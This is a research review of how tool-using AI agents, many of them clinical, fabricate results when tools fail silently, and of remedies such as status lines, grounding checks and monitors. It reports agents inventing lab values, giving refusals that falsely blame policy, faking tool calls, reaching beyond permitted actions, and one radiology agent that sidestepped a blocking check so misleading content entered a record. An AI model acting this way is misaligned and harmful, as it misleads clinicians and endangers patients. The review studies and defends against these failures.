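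Sethi and colleagues count both fabrications and unfaithful refusals in the share of dishonest responses. Their main analysis covers 688 of the questions. It leaves out the other 336, which ask for something outside the tool's described purpose, because a model that declined for that reason would be telling the truth. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the labels. A human annotator checked a sample of only 30 responses and agreed with 94.4% of the labels on questions within the tool's purpose.

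### The effect of an error message

When a short prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. None of the 172 responses after a server error or a timeout was dishonest. Across the six kinds of unsignalled failure, the average rate of dishonest responses was 18.8%.

| Dishonest responses (%) | No instruction about tool output | Told to use the returned value |
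|---|---|---|
| "ok", value redacted | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| "ok", value garbled | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| "ok", information out of date | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| "ok", required field absent | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| "ok", no data | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| "ok", reply cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Server error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| All | 10.2 | 14.1 |

An answer that merely repeats the unusable text, such as "The haemoglobin is [REDACTED]", counts towards the 45.3%, although no doctor would mistake it for a result. Sethi and colleagues do not report how many fabrications were of this kind and how many contained a new value, so the figure does not show how often the model invented a number.

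The "no data" row, at 8.1%, is the closest match to a test that nobody performed. Out-of-date information may be more dangerous in a hospital, because last month's haemoglobin looks like a valid result and could hide a new bleed. The model almost never warned that a value was doubtful, hedging in only one of the experiment's 5,111 responses.

Agents sometimes fabricate even after receiving an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which mainly studies partial data, found that agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of cases after the software refused them permission or asked them to log in. These rates were lower than those for failures that looked like successful replies.

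*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports a much higher fabrication rate of 56.6% for four models from OpenAI and Meta. All the failures in the study were unsignalled, and it defined fabrication more broadly, counting "no transactions found" if the model presented this as a verified fact. One of the examples is a reply that no profile data is available for a user, which many people would consider honest. The broader definition makes more sense for some medical questions. If the lookup of a patient's allergies fails and the agent reports that it found none, a nurse could take this to mean that the patient has no allergies.

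Models fabricate much less when a tool returns a value. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models with such tools in medicine and four other fields. The models added invented details in only 0.13% to 2.42% of the tasks that required a tool. Soni's models and definitions differ from those of Sethi and colleagues, so the size of the gap between their fabrication rates is uncertain, but the gap suggests that missing values cause much of the fabrication.

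Sethi and colleagues have not published a separate rate for medical questions, but they plan to release results for each record system with their data. The systems appear to have differed considerably. Their interval around the 14.1% average, which allows for differences between systems, runs from 8.1% to 20.8%. If the 688 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11.5% to 16.7%. The medical rate could therefore be well above or below the average, and it will be imprecise even once published, because the benchmark has only 64 medical questions.

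### Prompts that offer no alternative to answering

Removing the instruction to use the returned value lowered the share of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 10.2%. Sethi and colleagues repeated this comparison on three other models. The instruction raised the fabrication rate by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, by 15.3 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and by 6.2 for the larger gpt-oss-120b. The smaller models also had higher rates overall.

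This is good evidence that a prompt can make a model more likely to answer. However, a more forceful version of the instruction produced a rate of 12.1% in the main model, slightly lower than with the original wording, so stronger wording does not always increase the effect.

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software kit that comes with its own prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for what the model should do if a tool returned an error or an unusable result. In tests of three frameworks, the share of dishonest responses was 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI, whose prompt has the most forceful instruction to give a final answer. This is consistent with the idea that pressure to answer causes fabrication, but the prompts also differ in other ways. The researchers also used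 a simpler, single-turn procedure for CrewAI and LlamaIndex, so these rates are not strictly comparable with the 14.1%.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents that retried a failed call at least three times fabricated in only 7.0% of cases and reported the failure honestly in 82.2%. This is evidence against the idea that repeated retries leave agents short of steps and pressure them into making something up. Retrying seems to be a sign that the agent has noticed the problem.

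### One line before the answer

The most successful remedy was a short addition to the prompt, which told the model to write a line before answering that gave the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This cut dishonest responses from 97 of the 688 (14.1%) to six (0.87%). The model's response improved on 92 questions and got worse on one.

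Two other prompt changes helped less. Telling the model to verify the reply, without naming an alternative to answering, lowered the rate to 6.5%. Replacing the instruction to use the returned value with an instruction to verify lowered it to 4.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the status line works because it allows the model to do something other than answer.

This is plausible, but the status instruction also lists examples of failure: errors, empty results, null values, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. These cover most of the failures in the benchmark, so the list may account for part of the success. A model might do worse on a kind of failure that isn't listed.

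The researchers chose this remedy using eight of the record systems and tested it on the other eight. It also worked when they added it to the framework prompts, though less well. The rate fell from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. With CrewAI, it fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the eight test systems.

Ordinary software can also use the status line to detect fabrication, without another language model. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was an honest report in at least 99.7% of cases. When it left the line out, it fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases, so the software should treat a missing line as a warning. Some responses, however, correctly began with FAILED and then gave a false reason for the failure.

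The experiment doesn't show whether models would wrongly write FAILED after a successful lookup. Every lookup in it failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. Sethi and colleagues report no test of the status line with working tools. The planted-detail experiments of 2025 had the same weakness. In a hospital, a false FAILED could lead a doctor to repeat a blood test whose result was already in the record.

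### Software that lets the model skip the lookup

An agent can also invent a result without receiving a failed reply. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The medical tools could fetch a patient's record, check drugs for interactions and book an appointment. Gurram posted the study in April 2026 and later replaced its main measurements and withdrew several claims.

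A model could skip the lookup in this experiment because the software did not stop it after it had written a request, and gave priority to any line marked as a final answer. The model could request a patient's record and, in the same piece of text, write a final answer describing its contents. The software then accepted the answer and ended the task without carrying out the request. Hager and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem in 2024 by cutting the model off before it could write its own observation.

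Some models reported results without having received any. The share of runs in which this happened ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These are minimum figures, because the rule for counting fabrications missed about a third of those that a language model flagged. The nine commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of these they wrote a request and a final answer together.

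This shows how the lookups were skipped, but Gurram did not test the obvious remedy of stopping the model after each request. In the closest comparison, Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with its built-in tool-calling format. Gurram does not report how often Qwen2.5-14B fabricated with the built-in format. The software cannot be the only cause, because GPT-4.1-nano fabricated in just 0.5% of runs under the same conditions.

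A score based only on the final answer can miss the problem. In one set of 306 runs, a simple text comparison marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct. Gurram then checked which tools the model had called and whether the values in its answers matched the correct results, and only 5.6% of the runs passed. The model had called no tools in 94% of the runs.

This kind of fabrication does not seem to depend on whether the tools are simulated. Gurram ran four OpenAI models on the same 80 non-medical tasks with simulated and real tools. The models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

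The status line might not catch this error, because a model that makes up a lookup could also write that it succeeded. Software can catch the error more reliably by rejecting any answer that follows a request the software has not carried out.

### Training that rewards a guess

Prompts and software affect how often a model fabricates, but they do not explain why it tends to fabricate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward a model for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, makes a similar argument.

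*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) shows how scoring can give a model an incentive to guess. Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer. If its answer is right with probability p, its expected score is p − λ(1 − p), so answering is better than declining only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). In the usual training, λ is 0. A wrong answer then scores the same as declining, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If λ were 4, the model should answer only when it was more than 80% sure.

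To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a small open model to search Wikipedia and answer questions, using the usual reward. They then deleted the passages that contained the answers to some test questions. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of these questions. After 100 training steps, it declined only 3% to 14%, depending on the run.

Other training experiments suggest the same. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce refusals by more than 80% on maths problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. When such problems made up 10% of the training, the model largely recovered its ability to refuse.

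Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, suggest that the reward is only part of the explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions that required a tool but supplied no tools. The model invented a tool or a tool's output in 34.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning on tool tasks without written reasoning, the rate was 41.4%. When the same training required the model to reason before acting, the rate was 90.2%. But the model that reasoned also learned the training tasks much better, so more successful training may explain part of the difference.

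Training can also encourage a model to decline to answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, rewarded a search agent for declining questions it was unlikely to get right. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The reward needs careful adjustment, because a model trained without first being shown examples declined 99.9% of questions when the fixed reward for declining was just 0.05.

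The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Sethi and colleagues changed the reply and the prompt and measured fabrication each time, showing that both affect it. The evidence is less consistent for pressure to answer than for failures that are not signalled, because the more forceful instruction did not raise the fabrication rate. Gurram traced fabrications to the software's design but did not test a corrected version.

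The experiments show that training that rewards answers can make small models stop answering "I don't know" to encyclopaedia and maths questions. The same effect has been proposed as the reason a commercial model invents a haemoglobin value, but this is still only a proposal, because Sethi and colleagues did no training and nobody has repeated the experiments on a clinical agent.

### From test tools to hospital records

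The benchmark's failures are artificial, but real software also fails without reporting an error. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent queries to commercial data services. A search for people with the job level "vp" found 28,417, while the same search with "vice_president" found none. Both searches returned a success status, even though the second found no one only because the service did not recognise the term.

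Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer with such services. In 94 runs, the last reply contained no results because the service could not interpret the query. In 41% of these runs the model told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One model answered from memory that five to seven million engineers work at US companies. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in a form that software could check, failed queries on the affected field fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose platform they used. None of the services belonged to a hospital.

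The same ambiguity can arise in hospital records. A FHIR search that matches nothing normally returns a success status and an empty list, whether nobody measured the patient's troponin or the agent searched under the wrong code. Sethi and colleagues suggest that software convert unsignalled failures into explicit errors before the model sees them. Their results imply that this would help, but they have not tested it. In a hospital, the software would also need to distinguish a test nobody did from a search it could not interpret.

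Without that distinction, a report can be wrong even when the agent has invented nothing. An agent that searches under the wrong code might write "no troponin on record", and a doctor might then overlook a raised result. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that discussions of clinical AI should pay more attention to failures to find patient data. The status line would not solve this problem, since the agent would correctly write FAILED whether or not the result existed.

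A genuine value from the tool may not help either if it belongs to the wrong patient. Gurram tested a broader version of this mistake by changing one detail of the agent's first request, such as the patient, the city or the date. When the altered request ran without an error, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for the agents to notice the change and repeat the request correctly.

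Hospitals also tend to include privacy instructions in their prompts, which can make unfaithful refusals more common. When Singh told the models to protect private data and not to share restricted information, the rate of these refusals rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. Nine of the 15 unfaithful refusals involved medical records. The test included only two requests for medical records, and the four models answered them at most 32 times in total, so more than a quarter of those answers falsely blamed a policy. A doctor who reads such a refusal may look for someone with permission to view the record instead of reporting a system failure.

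Some clinical prompts already include instructions for reporting a missing value. Under one in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, the agent should write "not found in EHR". But when it calculates a clinical score such as SOFA, which measures organ failure, it should count missing components as 0 and mention this in the answer. In SOFA, 0 means that the organ is working normally. If a colleague copies only the total into another note, that note won't show that a missing liver test was scored as normal.

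Nobody has yet tested the status line on a clinical agent working through a whole case. In the benchmark, each question has one value and one reply, so a single line is enough. MIRA's patient with a cough and fever had about thirty blood results, three of them missing. Neither OK nor FAILED would describe that reply correctly, so the agent would need to give a separate status for each test.

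## Late 2026: partial data, and checking answers against what the tools returned

The laboratory reply to MIRA marked its three missing values, but software can also return only half of what an agent asked for without indicating that anything is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) tests how agents handle such replies. The tasks are not medical, but hospital software also returns partial data. The researchers also built a program that checks an agent's answer against what its tools returned.

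### A total from half the rows

The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks, each needing two to seven tool calls to read files, query a database or do arithmetic. In each run with a fault, the software disrupted one chosen call in one of nine ways. Some faults, such as a timeout, could clear on a retry, while others never did. Every task had another way to reach the right answer.

This produced 2,100 faulted runs. A language model compared each final answer with the known correct one. It labelled answers fabricated if they asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and honest failures if they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

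| Outcome of faulted runs (%) | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| All four, any fault | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |
| All four, partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| All four, permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |

Depending on the agent, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. Claude Haiku was right almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often.

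Fabrication has a broader meaning here than in the work of Sethi and colleagues, because it includes answers that an agent calculated correctly from incomplete data. In one task, the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added these correctly but reported the result as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was $48,750.

The 38.3% probably understates the danger of partial data. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. If every fabrication came from runs where data was missing, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

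An invented case shows how partial data could harm a patient. A woman starts a drug that can damage the kidneys, and the laboratory measures her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, daily for six days. The results are 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.6 mg/dL. The software returns only the first three, with a success status. The agent writes that her creatinine is stable, averaging 0.93, and recommends continuing the drug. Every number it used is real and the average is correct, but the missing results show that her kidneys are failing.

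This can happen even when nothing is broken. Many systems split long results into pages, and an agent may mistake the first page for the whole. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of biomedical tools, reports this mistake with a database of clinical trials. The software that runs an agent may also cut long tool outputs to a fixed length, as *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) explains.

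### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate through a mechanism they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on that data. They doubt that the main cause is repeated retries leaving agents short of steps.

To test this, they kept the task and the disrupted call the same and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The content of the reply therefore affects how often agents fabricate, but more for some models than others. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs after partial data and never after the message that data was unavailable, while the smaller Llama model fabricated in 37% and 33%.

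The fabrication rate was 7.0% for agents that retried three or more times and 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This difference is weaker evidence that retrying reduces fabrication than it seems, because the comparison counts only retries of calls that visibly failed, and a truncated reply looks like a success. Runs with partial data, where fabrication is most common, therefore tend to fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does.

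Two other results are better evidence against the idea that repeated retries cause fabrication. After agents were refused permission or asked to log in, the fabrication rate stayed low however often they retried. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or garbled data, agents repeated the affected call at most once, yet more than a quarter of those runs still ended in fabrication.

Written reasoning seems to help agents notice a problem. When the researchers made the agents act without it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% after partial data. An added instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data, where the rate was 40%. An agent cannot report a gap it has not noticed, so the retrieval-status line could also fail, because the agent would write OK.

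### Checking the answer against the data

A grounding check tests whether the values in an answer appear in, or follow from, the data that the tools returned. In an early version, Kaynar and colleagues simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. The model was judging correctness without a way to verify it, so the researchers moved most of the work into ordinary code:

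1. A program extracts the main values that the answer asserts. If it finds none, it asks the agent to restate the result.
2. The program looks for those values in everything the tools returned.
3. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. It does this before rejecting a value as missing, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
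4. If the answer passes, a language model checks only whether it addresses the question that the user asked.

When the check rejects an answer, the agent is told to correct it and may resubmit once, so a right answer rejected by mistake can still be accepted. If an agent invented "Troponin 0.01" after an empty reply, the second step would catch it.

The check belongs to a larger system called the Monitor, in which a stronger model also watches the agent's steps after an error and can intervene up to five times. With the Monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth step, the figures were 13.4% and 54.7%, so supervision during the task may account for part of the improvement. The benefit varied between agents. Claude Haiku fabricated less often, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

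The Monitor helped least with partial data, where it lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth step, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no Monitor. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the Monitor never acted, because it starts only after an error appears. Recalculation would not have exposed the wrong revenue total either, since the rows the agent received do add up to $32,000. The average creatinine of 0.93 would pass recalculation for the same reason.

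The second step also has a gap that matters more in medicine. It rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tools' output, so an answer with one genuine value can pass even if another is invented. The agent that missed a heart attack in the woman on dialysis cited a genuine troponin result and an invented normal CK-MB. A clinical check would have to examine each finding separately, including those stated without a number.

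*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested a stricter rule-based checker on *MedAgentBench*. Ghafouri took correct runs and changed a value in the agent's reasoning or answer so that it contradicted the record. The checker caught 70% of 60 such errors, twice the share caught by a majority of six language models.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that tried to record a pulmonary embolism as "definitely absent" and present this as a final report, citing a scan from elsewhere. After a check blocked the entry, the agent removed only the claim that the report was final, and the misleading content went into the record.

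*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. Code checks the source of the data, the arithmetic and the units, and then a model from a different provider reviews the answer. The reviewer can request a new database query but cannot supply a replacement number. The system allows one correction and declines to answer if the second attempt fails.

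### Guards that look for patterns

A simpler kind of guard looks for typical signs of a made-up answer instead of comparing values with the data. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) tested one on an agent for engineers who build metal parts by melting powder with a laser. The agent's tools predict the size of the pool of molten metal and the amount of spatter it throws out. When the tools worked, every spatter value the researchers scored matched the tools' output.

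They then removed the tools but kept the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the same prompt. In 80% of 725 runs the model wrote an imitation tool call as text, sometimes followed by invented results. When no tool has returned a usable result, the guard blocks any answer that contains a written-out tool call or a prediction in the expected units. It blocked 82% of the model's 755 answers, and none of 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool.

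The guard was much less effective when the researchers changed the prompt. With a neutral prompt that stated only the assistant's role, the model stopped writing imitation tool calls. But 90% of its answers to requests for predictions still contained numbers, verdicts or recommended settings, and none disclosed that the prediction tools were missing. The guard blocked only 12% of all answers. It blocked 11% when the prompt also told the model to admit that it had no tools. The 11% is less worrying because the model did admit this in 80% of its answers to requests for predictions, although most still offered estimates.

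So the 82% mainly reflects how well the guard's rules matched the errors from a single prompt. A hospital that changed its agent's prompt or model would need to test such a guard again.

Broader rules caught 62% of undisclosed predictions under the neutral prompt, up from 14%. Under the prompt that asked for honesty, they caught only 11%, because most of the remaining answers gave a verdict without a number. Banning such verdicts would also have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers. A clinical statement such as "no sign of heart damage" would pose the same difficulty, because it can be a fabrication or a sound conclusion.

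One remedy from this experiment, adding the true range to the tools' output, could work better in a hospital than the guard. When engineers asked about settings outside the range that the predictions covered, the agent invented that range in 8 of 50 runs, even though its tools were working. After the researchers made the change, the agent stated the range correctly in all 50 new runs. A laboratory tool that returns the normal range with every result would likewise leave an agent less to invent.

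### When "no record" is a failed search

A check that looks for asserted values can do little when an agent reports that it found no record. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (*PatientFlowSynth*, 2026) built a benchmark that can test such reports. They created matched versions of the charts of 225 synthetic patients, changing the evidence but not the question.

Suppose an agent has to check the claim that a patient received a vaccine at the last completed visit. One version of the chart lists the vaccination as completed, and another lists it as not done. A third version has no record of it, and a fourth has both entries. The agent must label the claim as supported, refuted, lacking sufficient evidence or subject to conflicting evidence, and cite the records that justify the label.

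FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", so an agent that searches for visits marked "completed" finds nothing. In the main experiment, the researchers explained this to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in one of two otherwise identical sets of 3,600 tasks. The share of tasks with correct labels, citations and searches rose from 40.7% to 51.3% with the explanation. But in the 900 cases where the evidence for a claim was missing, the share in which the model labelled that claim correctly fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

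Accuracy seems to have fallen because the explanation exposed errors of interpretation that failed searches had hidden. Without the explanation, the agent found the visit in only 661 of those 900 cases. When it failed to find the visit, it could answer "insufficient evidence" and be right by luck. With the explanation, it found the visit every time but then had to interpret the patient's other records, and often did so wrongly. Of the 226 labels that changed from right to wrong, 170 belonged to cases where the agent found the visit only with the explanation. Where it found the visit both times, its accuracy barely changed.

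An agent can accurately report that it found no evidence when it has searched in the wrong place, which matters for any experiment that counts honest reports. In an example from *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), an agent was asked how many times a patient's ostomy output had been recorded since a certain date. It searched the procedures instead of the observations, found no matches and answered 0. The correct number was 68.

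Complete instructions can largely solve the interpretation problem, at least on structured questions. Cuturrufo and colleagues edited the charts of 74 real patients from a public sample of MIMIC-IV and told two models how to search and cite. The models correctly labelled 1 of 296 missing-evidence cases without rules for reading the status of each record, and all 296 with them. In another experiment, an incomplete note that explained which laboratory statuses count as usable, but left out other conditions, raised one model's unsupported positive labels from 3 to 15 of 32 missing-evidence cases.

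### Tracing each item in a plan

Orders need a source as much as test results do. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Its prompt requires every item in the plan to trace back to a specific statement in the conversation. Even "follow-up in two weeks" counts as fabrication if nobody discussed it. If the plan included a plausible blood test that the doctor never mentioned, a colleague might order it, believing the doctor wanted it.

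A second language model splits the finished note into claims and compares each with the transcript. In separate calls, the same model checks whether the note is complete and well organised. If the note fails, the system rewrites only the sections with problems. On 250 synthetic conversations, 26.8% of a small model's first drafts passed, and 75.2% of its notes passed within three rounds. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 74.8% and 98.4%. Checking cost only about 11 cents per GPT-4.1 note, although it made up 91% of the total cost.

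These pass rates do not show how well the rule about plans works, because Fatehi and colleagues did not compare notes written with and without it. Their checks are also looser than the rule. The prompt forbids "continue to monitor" unless someone discussed it, but the checking model is told to skip generic items such as "monitor symptoms". If the checking model classes an unsupported claim as not mentioned in the conversation, the claim does not lower the accuracy score that decides whether the note passes, although a separate rule rejects the note if the claim is critical. An approved plan could therefore still include a minor test that nobody discussed.

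### Real values in the wrong place

An agent can report a real value from the wrong date. *ART* (2026), an analysis of errors on *MedAgentBench*, found that agents often returned an old result because they had not asked the server to sort results by date. If last month's potassium is in the tool's output, a check that only looks for the number will accept it as today's.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a check fails on scientific papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in their sample existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that looked only for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these. The rate could differ in hospital records, but they also contain many similar numbers. For example, a potassium of 4.2 may appear several times in one patient's chart.

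Their own checker also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. Human reviewers could trace 78 of 85 claims that it certified. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and reviewers could trace more than half of the claims it did not certify. A hospital using such a checker should therefore send uncertified values to a person instead of deleting them.

The value may also belong to another patient. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested software that checks whose record each result came from, rereads the official record and retrieves every page of results. Retrieving every page would have recovered the last three creatinine values in the invented case. On tasks that the models could complete when there were no faults, the software raised the success rate under various faults by 14 to 47 percentage points, depending on the model.

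But Zhan and colleagues also found harmful side effects. With the software, Llama 3.1 8B left the record in an unsafe state in 174 of 202 faulted runs that required an order or other entry, up from 125 without it. In another set of tasks, the software replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, and Qwen3.5 9B succeeded in 297 of 732 faulted runs instead of 481. The software also cannot correct a search in which the agent left out the dates it needed.

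Even the right value from the right patient can lead to a false conclusion. Liu and colleagues describe a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were underactive because her pituitary gland was not stimulating them. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the relevant records, including a raised level of renin, a hormone that helps control blood pressure. It wrongly concluded from the renin result that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased, and recommended fludrocortisone. She did not need this drug, which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. The renin result was genuine, so a grounding check would not have flagged it.

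A system can also reach a correct conclusion through a poor investigation. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on auditing patient records and citing their evidence. In the worst-affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved a shortcut that the clinicians' rules prohibited.

To catch errors like these, a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In a small test of *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, a language model compared claims with passages from a guideline. It rejected 16 of 20 unsupported claims and accepted all 20 supported ones.

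## November 2026: how often agents ordered tests that were unavailable

Checking an agent's final answer cannot prevent the orders it placed before giving that answer. Wu and colleagues examined those orders in EDBench-CP, the chest-pain benchmark they published in November 2026. They kept separate counts of requests the software could not carry out and orders for tests the patient never had.

### How the benchmark treats a missing test

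EDBench-CP does not select patients by diagnosis, unlike the 2024 test on real hospital records, which covered four abdominal diseases. The 94 most common diagnoses account for half of the 9,302 encounters in EDBench-CP. The ten models worked through the same 400 encounters. In 139 of these, the patient had a time-critical condition: a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery).

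The medical history, physical examination and vital signs are free, while scans cost from $33 for a chest X-ray to $281 for a CT angiogram. One blood order returns every value from that sample. Ordering the same test again releases the next result in the record, so an agent can track a patient's troponin level over several hours.

If the original team never did the test, the software replies that no further result is available. It charges the full price, flags the step and does not invent a value. It gives the same reply when the agent has already seen every result of that kind. The reply does not rule out a result later, and checking again is often sensible in a hospital. The prompt lists the permitted actions and advises against ordering everything, but it has no instruction on what to do when a result is missing.

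### A second scan for $281

One of the published episodes concerns a 62-year-old man with sharp pain on the right side of his chest. In this run, the agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also received images of the ECG. It ordered an ECG, a chest X-ray and a D-dimer test. The D-dimer result was twice the upper limit of normal. The agent then ordered a CT angiogram to look for a clot in the lungs. There was no clot, but the scan showed a flap in the wall of the descending aorta, a sign of dissection.

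The agent recognised the dissection and considered whether it needed another scan to see how far the tear extended. It concluded twice that the first scan was enough, but still ordered a CT angiogram. The software returned a message that no further result was available and charged another $281, 43% of the episode's $655 total cost. The agent then checked the vital signs and gave the right diagnosis.

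The first scan stopped at the upper abdomen, and the agent's reasoning shows that it placed the second order to scan the whole aorta. The software has only one command for a CT angiogram, so the second order looks like a pointless repeat in the log.

It is also unclear how Wu and colleagues count cases like this one. They define a flagged step as one where nothing in the record matches the request, so the second scan should not be flagged, because the record contains a CT angiogram. They describe their published rates as requests that returned nothing because the record lacked the study, but do not explain how they treated an extra request for a study that the record contained only once.

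### Requests outside the permitted list

In 5.3% of episodes, the models made requests that the software could not carry out. Most were attempts to treat the patient, call a consultant or wait. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they were managing the patient, rather than as if they lacked medical knowledge.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It gives the model the role of an emergency physician, who would normally treat patients and call consultants. It lists what the agent can do but does not explicitly forbid treatment. Wu and colleagues did not test whether telling the agent plainly that it may only investigate would reduce these requests.

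Some of the requests are also medically sound. Doctors often have to wait a few hours and measure troponin again. In the simulator, an agent does this by ordering troponin a second time, which immediately releases the next blood draw. An agent that asks to wait instead has misunderstood the software, but its medical plan may be right.

The same can be true of a request for coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries), which the simulator does not offer. *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department* describes a man with two previous heart attacks whose first ECG showed only minor changes and whose early troponin results did not indicate a third. A repeat ECG showed that he was having another heart attack, and coronary angiography found the blocked artery. An agent that requested angiography for such a patient in EDBench-CP would add to the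 5.3%, which is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents try to exceed their authority.

### Orders for tests that the record lacks

A list of permitted actions cannot stop an agent from ordering a permitted test that has no recorded result. Agents placed such orders far more often than they made impossible requests, and the rate varied fivefold between models.

| Model | Requests with no result (%) | Median cost per patient ($) | Median cost if those requests were free ($) | Time-critical diagnoses missed (%) | Mean diagnostic score (1–5) |
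|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.4 | 105 | 93 | 30.2 | 3.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 17.8 | 328 | 257 | 39.6 | 2.97 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.9 | 374 | 257 | 24.5 | 3.25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.3 | 341 | 138 | 35.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.3 | 419 | 254 | 40.3 | 2.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.6 | 425 | 183 | 37.4 | 2.91 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 33.2 | 327 | 105 | 45.3 | 2.73 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 39.7 | 332 | 138 | 34.5 | 3.03 |
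| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.6 | 389 | 140 | 36.0 | 2.82 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 60.2 | 422 | 120 | 25.9 | 3.08 |

These rates depend on how many different tests an agent orders that are missing from the record, and on how often it repeats each order. Suppose an agent orders six different tests and one is missing. If it orders each test once, 17% of its requests (1 of 6) return nothing. If it orders the missing test 13 times and the others once, the share rises to 72% (13 of 18), although still only one test is missing.

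Much of Hulu-Med's high rate came from ordering the same unavailable test repeatedly. At least a quarter of its episodes ran to the 20-step limit, and in those episodes about 13 of the 20 steps were repeat orders, most often for a CT angiogram.

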